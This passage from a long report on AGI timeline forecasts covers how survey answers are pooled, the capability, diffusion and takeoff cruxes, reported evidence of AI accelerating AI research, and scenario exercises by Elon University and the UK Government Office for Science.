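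But AI Impacts never asked anyone the combined question, and merging two incompatible forecasts doesn't make the result correct. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are also far apart. That is a fair point about consistency, but giving the two forecasts equal weight is still a choice, and counting every respondent equally would have given an earlier date. For the 2024 round that Portfolio describes, a combined date could fall anywhere in the 56 years between the two results, depending on the weights.

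The change he is most confident in, which doesn't affect the date, is shading the area around the curve to show the middle half of the experts. Their answers run from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He didn't draw a wider band because one containing 95% of the experts would cover almost the whole chart and tell readers little.

### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

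LEAP's date for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. To turn it into an ordinary forecast, you multiply:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

With the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, including the 80% chance of AGI before 2100, this gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

For an unconditional chance of 50%, the conditional curve has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% halfway, in 2057 or 2058. The true year is probably slightly earlier, because the curve seems to flatten as it rises, taking 11 years to go from 25% to 50% and 15 years from 50% to 75%.

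The condition matters more for later dates. For the unconditional chance to reach 75%, the conditional chance has to reach about 94%. A straight line between 2065 and 2100 therefore moves the 75% date from 2065 to about 2091. The unconditional chance never reaches 90% before 2100, because the panel's median for the whole period is 80%.

These figures are calculated as if the panel's medians were one person's beliefs, which they may not be. An example with three invented panelists shows how far off the figures can be.

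| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians of the two answers gives 40%, as it does for LEAP. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers and then taking the median gives only a 20% chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians could also give a figure that is too low, and measuring the error for LEAP requires the individual answers.

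Medians cause similar trouble when people divide 100% among several outcomes. Suppose three experts estimate the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second gives 20%, 70% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 20% and 70%. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%. Murphy and colleagues report averages for LEAP's questions of this kind because averages always add up to 100%.

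### Two camps behind one number

Opinion on FAOL is more polarised than any single date can show. In Adamczewski's charts for 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI answers also spread widely but never split this sharply.

If 51 of 101 experts give an event a 2% chance of happening by 2080 and the other 50 give it 98%, the mean is about 50%, which none of them believes. The median is 2%, but it would jump to 98% if one person switched sides. Although a few extreme answers have little effect on the median, it is unstable when experts are split almost evenly between two distant answers.

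Some of the split over FAOL may come from the method. For people who answered in the fixed-years format, the probabilities for years after 2073 come from a fitted curve. The two question formats also push answers in different directions. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

He recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of a median year. These show uncertainty but not disagreement, so a panel should also publish the range of answers its members gave for at least one year, with a histogram if the answers form clusters. Murphy and colleagues do much of this for LEAP. They chart the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts, warn that these are not confidence intervals, and add a pooled distribution for some questions.

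A panel should also name its pooling rule, give the result for each wording separately, and count the people who answered "never", because a gamma curve hides them. If a question has a condition, the panel should multiply each member's answer by that member's probability for the condition before combining the answers. Publishing the anonymous individual answers lets other people try different ways of combining them. AI Impacts did this, so Adamczewski could rerun the whole calculation.

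## Forecasts argued from trends and models, and where their authors part

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and spending. In a recorded conversation, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, they tried to work out why they drew such different conclusions from the same figures. Erdil thought AI would need 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, and Barnett thought 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which a forum user posted without checking it against the recording. By that account, most of the gap came from their disagreement about whether acting as an agent is much harder than doing specialised tasks well.

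Survey respondents give a number, usually without their reasons. People who argue publicly for a date have to state their assumptions, so readers can see which one produces the date. Sarma and colleagues sort those assumptions into three cruxes: whether current methods can reach human level (capability), how fast capability spreads through the economy (diffusion), and whether AI that does AI research speeds up its own development (takeoff).

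### Whether current methods can reach human level

People who think current methods are enough rely mainly on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as developers add computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has given a principled reason why they should fail at any particular size. The resulting systems are competent at coding, mathematics, medicine and much else, which suggests that they are learning something general. On this view, human-level AI needs more computing power and data, plus steady improvements in training and in the tools built around a model.

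*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a large study of ordinary office work by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), supports part of this. Experienced workers graded the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, roughly 60% of the output was good enough to use without edits in the second quarter of 2024, and more than 70% was by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the success rate on most of these tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

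The researchers call that an upper bound because limits on computing power or a shortage of new algorithms could slow progress. They also kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, so the sample excludes purely physical work.

Those who think current methods will fall short expect different obstacles. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that today's systems lack a model of how the world works and can't reason properly about causes, and he has proposed a different architecture to fix this. Emily Bender and colleagues argue that fluent language doesn't require understanding. Developers may also run out of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, and it's unclear whether machine-written text can replace it.

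Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Test scores have since risen a great deal. GPT-3 had scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the level of human experts. These gains contradict the prediction that scores would stall, but high scores can still hide a lack of understanding. That worry has some basis, since researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training.

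An expert can doubt current methods and still expect human-level AI soon. Sarma and colleagues pair the belief that deep learning has fundamental limits with a date in the 2050s or later, and cite LeCun's criticisms for that belief. But LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", earlier than the AI Impacts date at the time, 2047. He thinks the field is taking the wrong approach but expects somebody to build the right kind of system fairly soon. The AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough may have thought the same.

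The doubters' case for a late date is stronger if current systems can't invent their own replacement, because a person would then have to come up with the missing idea. Running millions of these systems as researchers wouldn't bring it any closer.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on existing tests, so higher scores alone shouldn't change anyone's mind. Doubters should reconsider if the models also do well on unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long projects with many dependent steps. If performance on these stays patchy despite the extra computing power, believers should reconsider. Nobody has a reliable test that distinguishes real generalisation from a very good blend of remembered examples, so the two sides may look at the same model and disagree about which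 they are seeing.

### How a model turns assumptions into a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the best-known early attempt to calculate when transformative AI could arrive. Her "biological anchors" model used the computing capacity of the human brain to estimate how much computing power such a system would need, then projected when developers could afford that much.

Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, but even large errors change the forecast date by relatively little. If affordable computing power grows tenfold every two years, correcting an estimate that is 1,000 times too low delays the date by six years. The deeper objection was that, however carefully Cotra did the calculation, it gave readers who doubted the comparison with the brain no reason to change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the model, said it was for bounding timelines,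 not for pinpointing them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, starts from what AI systems can do. Its main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, and Eli Lifland. They define several milestones:

- An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
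- A Superhuman AI Researcher could take over AI research as a whole.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, could automate all white-collar work.

None of these requires robots, so a TED-AI could exist decades before AI Impacts' HLMI. An Automated Coder needs to be good at only one profession.

The group's model uses METR's time horizons to set how much "effective compute" an Automated Coder would need. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.) *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August revision, describes this step. The full model also simulates AI speeding up its own development. A much simpler version shows how the assumptions become a date:

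wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose that in January 2027 the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times the current horizon, or just under seven doublings. If it needs three working years, the ratio is 375, or about 8.6 doublings.

| Requirement | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
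|---|---|---|
| One year of work | 28 months: spring 2029 | 49 months: early 2031 |
| Three years of work | 34 months: late 2029 | 60 months: end of 2031 |

Tripling the length of project an Automated Coder must be able to handle, which people often argue about, adds only six to eleven months, because it adds just 1.6 doublings. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven has a larger effect in this calculation, since it multiplies the whole wait by 1.75.

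The table assumes a constant pace. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take about 21 months instead of 28. The horizon would then become infinite after 40 months, which suggests either that the assumption can't hold for long or that "length of task" stops being a useful measure for a system that capable.

The starting point is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work because a machine must be able to mark them as passed or failed. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on their staff's actual work. If the true horizon in the example were one hour instead of 16, the calculation would need four more doublings, adding 16 months at the faster pace and 28 at the slower one.

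Naam also found, more importantly, that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the real-world forecast needs a longer doubling time as well as a lower starting point. The data cover only four months at one company, but they are about what people want to forecast. He had almost nothing comparable from Anthropic, which hadn't released figures in the same detail.

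Mertens and colleagues' results raise another doubt about horizons. In their data, making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, starting from 60%. Because success falls so slowly with task length, a small improvement in a model greatly lengthens the tasks it can do at a given success rate. They find that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, while the same progress raises the success rate on tasks of a fixed length by 8 to 10 points a year. A horizon that doubles every few months therefore needn't mean sudden mass automation.

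The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both later and earlier as its authors changed their assumptions. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, though he still thought 2027 the most likely single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. At the end of 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

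A large part of the delay in the December 2025 model came from the group becoming less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The disagreement about takeoff therefore affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive as well as what will happen afterward.

### How fast capability spreads through the economy

The argument for fast diffusion is that a sufficiently capable system would do much of the work of adoption itself, so firms needn't have become quicker at adopting new tools. The system could learn how a company works, adapt to its software and solve the problems that now slow deployment. Pressure from competitors and rival governments would also speed adoption. Electric motors, by contrast, required owners to rebuild their factories and couldn't help plan the changes.

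Revenue growth gives some support to this side. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Customers rarely increase their spending that fast on something they aren't using. By November, however, Patel was asking a guest on his podcast why revenue growth was slowing.

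The case for slow diffusion rests on obstacles outside the software. Companies need regulatory approval, someone has to accept liability, managers have to reorganise their departments, and physical work needs robots and factories that take years to build. Workers and voters may also object. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is a standard statement of this view, point out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. Their position is about AI's effects, so it doesn't commit them to a late date for human-level capability.

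The early economic statistics fit the slow view, though they don't refute the fast one. A study of Danish labour-market data found minimal effects from AI up to early 2024. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range but noticeably worse work on tasks outside it. Economists have also described a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising and training before a new technology shows up in output. Productivity figures would therefore be flat in the early years of a transformation, whether slow or fast, just as they would be if no transformation were under way.

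People can hold surprising combinations of views. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they thought AGI was about three decades away. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a repost of the episode's description, gives their timelines as "2045+" and says they found an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expected AI to make the economy double every year or two, which is growth of 41% to 100% a year.

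Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away in his 2025 interview with Patel, but he expected it to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. He and Erdil would thus give nearly opposite answers depending on whether a survey question was about the technology or the economy. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* objects that Karpathy's two forecasts are inconsistent, and that he must in effect be denying that the AI would be as capable as the term "AGI" implies. Someone who thinks AI will spread slowly through the economy would see no contradiction, at least for the first few years.

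To find out how much disagreement about economic growth comes from disagreement about AI, Karger and colleagues' 2026 study had people, including economists, AI experts and superforecasters, forecast growth under the same assumptions about AI progress. In a made-up example, an economist thinks rapid AI progress is 20% likely and expects annual growth of 4% with it and 2% without it, so her overall forecast is 2.4%. An engineer expects the same growth in each case but thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, so his overall forecast is 3.6%. If both assume rapid progress, they both forecast 4%, which shows that their original forecasts differed only because they disagreed about how likely rapid progress is.

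If the engineer expects 20% growth with rapid progress, the two still differ by 16 percentage points when they assume the same scenario, and evidence about what AI can do won't narrow that gap. The experts in the study expected exceptional growth only in the fastest scenarios, so their answers clearly depended on the technology. But an economist who accepts the rapid scenario can still expect a very different economy from the one Erdil expects.

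Sarma and colleagues think diffusion is the hardest crux to settle gradually, because each side already has an explanation for today's figures. People on the fast side would have to concede much of their argument if a system that can do most office work had been on sale for five years and national productivity had barely moved. People on the slow side should change their minds if hospitals, banks and builders, which have real barriers to change, reorganise around AI within months. Neither observation is possible until much better systems exist.

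### AI that does AI research

Most of the very early dates assume a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems. People call the result an intelligence explosion if it is fast enough, but they measure speed differently. In 2014 Nick Bostrom called the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

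Nearly everyone agrees that AI can help with AI research, but they disagree about whether that help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose AI improves in steps, and the first step takes a year. Each step makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next step needs 1.2 times as much research because the easy discoveries have already been made. Each step then takes 0.8 times as long as the last, and ten steps take about four and a half years. If each step instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and the next needs 1.5 times as much research, each step takes 1.25 times as long as the last, and ten steps take 33 years.

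People who expect a rapid takeoff think the world resembles the first case, and that the takeoff could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed. People who expect persistent bottlenecks think it resembles the second, because experiments need chips and data that better software can't supply. They think a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence. Christiano took a position between the two in 2018, expecting AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage.

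For years there was very little direct evidence, until METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks investigating the company. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead.

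Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR, taking all its evidence together, gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months and the whole trend sped up by the same factor, the seven doublings in the earlier example would take 38 months at the low end of that range and 16 at the high end.

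The report was the AI Futures Project's biggest reason for moving its forecasts earlier. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the group's forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Kokotajlo had earlier put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%.

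Christiano, whom Sarma and colleagues had cited as their main source for the gradual view, moved even further. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he told Patel there was a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, unless developers slow down.

The METR report warrants caution. Anthropic blacked out most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including much of what METR found most convincing. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. The scores also come from well-specified tests, where Naam says progress looks better than it is. In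 addition, METR depended on Anthropic for access.

Some of the supporting evidence is weak because it relies on self-reported productivity. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. In METR's own randomised trial, published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own productivity.

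The alarmed forecasters aren't independent of one another either. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, and several revised their dates within days because of the same partly redacted document. Four revisions based on one report are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Thezvi, who takes the danger very seriously, thinks some of the forecasters have overreacted after previously reacting too slowly. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

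A believer in rapid takeoff should reconsider if AI does a growing share of the research but progress doesn't speed up, since the extra help would then only be making up for harder problems. Someone who expects bottlenecks should reconsider if progress keeps accelerating for another year or two without a matching rise in computing power, and outsiders can confirm the acceleration in real research as well as on benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues suggest two warning signs for anyone who forecasts a late arrival: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

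### Company leaders and other named forecasters

The table lists the most recent position given here for each person, in their own terms. The forecasts are not all about the same event.

| Forecaster | What is to arrive | When | Date of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
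| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | Median 2027 | November 2026 |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, perhaps within a few | February 2026 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade" | October 2024 |
| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade | 2025 |
| Erdil | AGI | 2045 or later | 2025 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic transformation | Decades | 2025 |

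Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the only head of an AI company on the list, and his forecast shows why such predictions are hard to weigh. His 90% figure comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic had made a bolder official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher made that forecast precise and gave it about a 6% chance, though he thought the company deserved some credit for making a prediction at all.

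Company leaders profit from forecasting early dates, which attract investors and staff. These forecasts can help bring about what they predict, because the money they attract pays for more chips. Leaders also have reputations to protect, and a founder who has promised AGI for years can't easily announce that it is far off.

AI developers do know things that outsiders don't. METR's estimate of a doubled pace relied on three internal models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with only the public models, you could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Someone who dismissed Anthropic's claims as marketing and looked only at what the public could test would have missed the change of pace.

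Self-interest doesn't always lead AI companies to exaggerate their progress, either. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, two years of progress in one, by which it plans to have stronger safeguards in place. In August 2026 it said it hadn't reached that point, and METR's estimate for October put it roughly there. A company that wanted only to exaggerate its progress would have claimed to reach the threshold early. Amodei has also publicly asked the whole industry to slow down, which is unusual for someone selling AI, although a cynic might say it also advertises how powerful the product is.

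It makes sense to take AI company leaders seriously on what their systems can do now and how fast those systems are improving. Their forecasts of how the rest of the economy will use AI deserve more skepticism, because the leaders have no private data on how hospitals, for example, will behave in 2032.

Kokotajlo and Erdil talked in November 2026. By Patel's account, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. That gap is much smaller than their published dates would suggest, and Erdil had found the whole idea implausible in 2025. They also agreed on much of what to do, which is understandable, since a 20% chance of something so large within a little over two years already justifies most of the precautions that a better-than-even chance would.

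## Scenario exercises and what they do with divergent dates

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about the odds of an intelligence explosion but agreed on many precautions. Scenario planners try to reach that kind of agreement routinely by writing several scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures, so that a government or company can prepare for AI without first settling when human-level AI will arrive.

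### How planners build a set of scenarios

Planners first choose a horizon year, such as 2030 or 2040. They list the critical uncertainties, the things that will matter most by then and that nobody can predict well, and give each two or more possible outcomes. Then they combine the outcomes in every way, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write up a few of the rest as stories.

Jamais Cascio, a fellow at the Institute for the Future, did a very small scenario exercise for a collection of expert views on 2040 that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center gathered in late 2023. He chose two uncertainties: whether people can see how AI affects their lives and make choices about it, and whether AI systems can recognise and refuse illegal or unethical orders. Each has two possible outcomes, so combining them gives four scenarios.

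| | AI can refuse bad orders | AI follows every order |
|---|---|---|
| People can see AI's role and make choices about it | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| People mostly can't | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

Cascio considers Careful Choices the healthiest of the four scenarios, and And Then It Got Worse depressingly close to life in the 2020s. The arrival of AGI isn't one of his uncertainties. He thinks AGI is unnecessary for Careful Choices and unlikely in AI as Infrastructure. For the other two, he describes only what AGI would lead to if it existed. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both use his table.

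The number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office, which advises UK ministers on science, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible scenarios. The office then tested every outcome against every other. A full check takes 40 judgments, because five uncertainties form ten pairs, with four combinations of outcomes each. Ruling out one such combination, such as very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, removes eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2³ = 8 ways.

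Thirteen scenarios remained, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, which aren't necessarily the five most likely. At the earlier stage, the planners can also drop a scenario that somebody considers quite probable if they think two of its features are incompatible.

A scenario exercise doesn't need an agreed arrival date, because participants start with a fixed year and describe what the world might look like then, instead of estimating when a particular event will happen. Suppose Ines expects AI to match most office workers by 2029, and Paul expects it by 2055. If each admits that the other might be right, they can still agree that a plan for 2030 should cover a world with such AI and a world without it.

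The horizon year determines which disagreements need separate scenarios. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2090 both describe a world without AGI in 2030, but for a horizon of 2060 they need separate scenarios because only the first expects AGI by then.

### Elon University's canvassing on 2040

*Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports on the whole collection to which Cascio contributed. Elon University directly invited 2,000 people, including technologists, business leaders, officials, academics and activists. Some were on its list because they had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. Invitees could pass the link on to others.

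Between 4 October and 6 November 2023, 328 people answered at least one question, 251 answered multiple-choice questions, and 166 wrote an answer to the main open question. At most 16% of the invitees took part, and the share may be lower because some respondents may have received the link from a friend.

The canvassing drew respondents from a range of occupations, not specifically AI research. Of those who named their main area of interest, a third were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 14% were futurists or consultants, and only 9% were technology developers or administrators. Rainie and Anderson call the canvassing "nonscientific" because the sample wasn't random.

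Most of the multiple-choice questions asked whether AI's impact by 2040 would be more positive or more negative for 25 aspects of life, from privacy to public transport. On privacy, 79% expected more harm than good. On day-to-day work tasks, 72% expected more good than harm. (The published percentages for the criminal justice system add up to 128%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

The open question followed these. It asked respondents to consider the spread of AI through daily life and through social, economic and political systems, then asked, "how will life have changed by 2040?" It also asked what stood out as most significant and why, and what people were most likely to gain and lose in the next 15 or so years.

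Nobody had to give an arrival date for AGI. The nearest thing was a multiple-choice question about how likely it was that there would be "a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved". The answers split almost evenly:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% |
| Somewhat likely | 26% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 25% |
| Don't know | 6% |

These answers still imply a rough date. If "likely" means a better than even chance, 45% of respondents thought such a consensus by 2040 was more likely than not, and 49% thought it was less likely than that. The median respondent put the chance slightly below half, so the group's median year for the consensus would be a little after 2040.

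AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the same month, and their combined answers gave a date of 2047 for HLMI. The similarity between the two results may be a coincidence, since the Elon question didn't define AGI and asked when scientists would agree that it exists, which could be years after it arrives.

### Incompatible futures, side by side

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, gave one of the written answers in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's chapter on gains and losses. He predicted self-improving AGI in three to 15 years, or between 2026 and 2038, and thought progress would have to be "astonishingly slow" for it to take until 2040. He then set that forecast aside and described what 2040 would be like without AGI.

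Herd's essay therefore describes a future he didn't expect. A reader relying on the essays alone might count him among those who foresee cheap personal assistants and job losses in 2040, but his actual forecast was far more dramatic.

Axel Bruns, a professor of digital media in Australia, called super-intelligent AGI "a convenient fiction" that AI vendors promote to create hype. He expected language models to become like drones or 3D printers, with many suppliers and little oversight. Klaus Bruhn Jensen, a professor of communications in Copenhagen, expected AI to change daily life by 2040 about as much as the internet did between the 1990s and the 2020s.

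Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who co-directed Stanford's AI Index Report for 2023, described two versions of 2040 in the scenarios chapter from the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Generative AI is still "seductive but maddeningly unreliable" in one, while in the other developers have fixed its main faults and it can do highly skilled jobs in law, medicine and banking. He thought that getting from the first to the second would require a new architecture and that more data would never be enough. He had "no idea whether the problem is solvable or by when".

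Perrault's answer shows how scenarios can help a forecaster answer honestly. Using two scenarios, he could describe both outcomes in detail without giving a date, whereas a fixed-probabilities question would have required him to give a year for his 50% chance.

The editors, Rainie and Anderson, did little to reconcile these views. They grouped the essays under five themes, including the need to rethink what it means to be human and the danger that AI will enfeeble people. None of the themes is about timing, so an essay that takes superhuman machines for granted can appear beside one about better chatbots.

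The introduction to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's chapter on gains and losses mentions a contributor who observed that many experts expect AGI in three to 15 years. This appears to paraphrase Herd, who had presented the range as his own prediction, so the editing made opinion look more settled than it was.

### Why no consensus appeared

Much of the variety in this collection came from the way the canvassing worked, so it doesn't prove that experts can't agree about AGI by 2040. The open question was about the effects of AI on life, and a person can discuss privacy or schooling without having a view on when AGI will arrive. The canvassing also had only one round, so contributors couldn't revise their answers as they would in a Delphi study, though the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that revision might have changed little.

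The contributors also used the term AGI to mean different things. Herd wrote of a system that would be "self-aware, agentic, self-improving". Cascio contrasted AGI with a "non-sapient" system, so he seems to think AGI must be sapient. Perrault thought reliable systems able to do skilled professional work would bring us closer to AGI. Bruns rejected the idea of machines with the power to destroy humanity. A system that did a lawyer's job reliably but had no self-awareness and threatened nobody would match Perrault's second scenario but not Herd's description of AGI, and it would give Bruns no reason to change his mind.

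Some of the disagreement is real. Herd and Perrault both knew the technology well but differed on the capability crux, whether current methods were on course for human-level AI. No shared definition would reconcile someone who expects AGI within 15 years with someone who doesn't know whether anyone can build it. But the canvassing can't show how much of the variation is real disagreement, because contributors were never asked to date the same clearly defined event.

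### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK's scenarios are much more systematic. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the first set, which the office prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and made public in April 2025. The office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for the scenarios and a companion paper on risks. It left out any policies that the UK might adopt, so that officials could use the scenarios to test their own. It also left out any largely benign future, since most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require government action.

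The June 2026 edition again has five scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science updated them with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the UK's technology department. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
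|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that the best systems are cheap and open. A high score for security means that AI systems act as intended and that people can contain misuse.

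The capability column is where the office deals with disagreement over speed. It has only three values, one for each "trajectory":

- Progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- Progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, including most of what a remote worker does.
- Progress takes off, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

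The first trajectory fits the view of people who doubt that current methods can reach human level, and the third fits the view of those who expect AI to speed up AI research. The office doesn't choose between them, saying that AGI could come well after 2030 if today's architecture has fundamental limits, and before 2030 if developers can scale up current techniques fast enough. It also advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before anyone reaches it.

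People can expect the same trajectory for different reasons. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power, data and current designs. In Open Frontier, it slows because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A critic of deep learning and an enthusiast who fears a war over Taiwan could therefore both expect progress to slow.

The office also separates the speed of progress from the speed of adoption. It compares adoption in Slow Burn to the spread of electricity in the early 20th century, in Open Frontier to the spread of the internet, and in Augmented Growth to the spread of smartphones in the 2010s. In the other two scenarios, firms adopt AI faster than any earlier technology. The office gives each comparison its own scenario rather than deciding whether electricity is the right one.

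But the table has no scenario that combines high capability with low adoption. Whenever capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow won't find that future in the table. The Government Office for Science concedes that costs, laws and organisational habits could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable.

None of the scenarios clearly reaches HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030. Even in Take-Off, robots can do complex work in many industries but not all. For both Take-Off and Transformation Economy, the office thinks it increasingly likely that large-scale automation of physical labour will arrive by 2040.

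### What counts as "continued" progress

Calling one trajectory a continuation is a kind of forecast, because someone has to decide which trend is continuing. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's time horizon for the best models reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and has been doubling roughly every seven months. In the middle trajectory, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take an experienced person "a month or longer".

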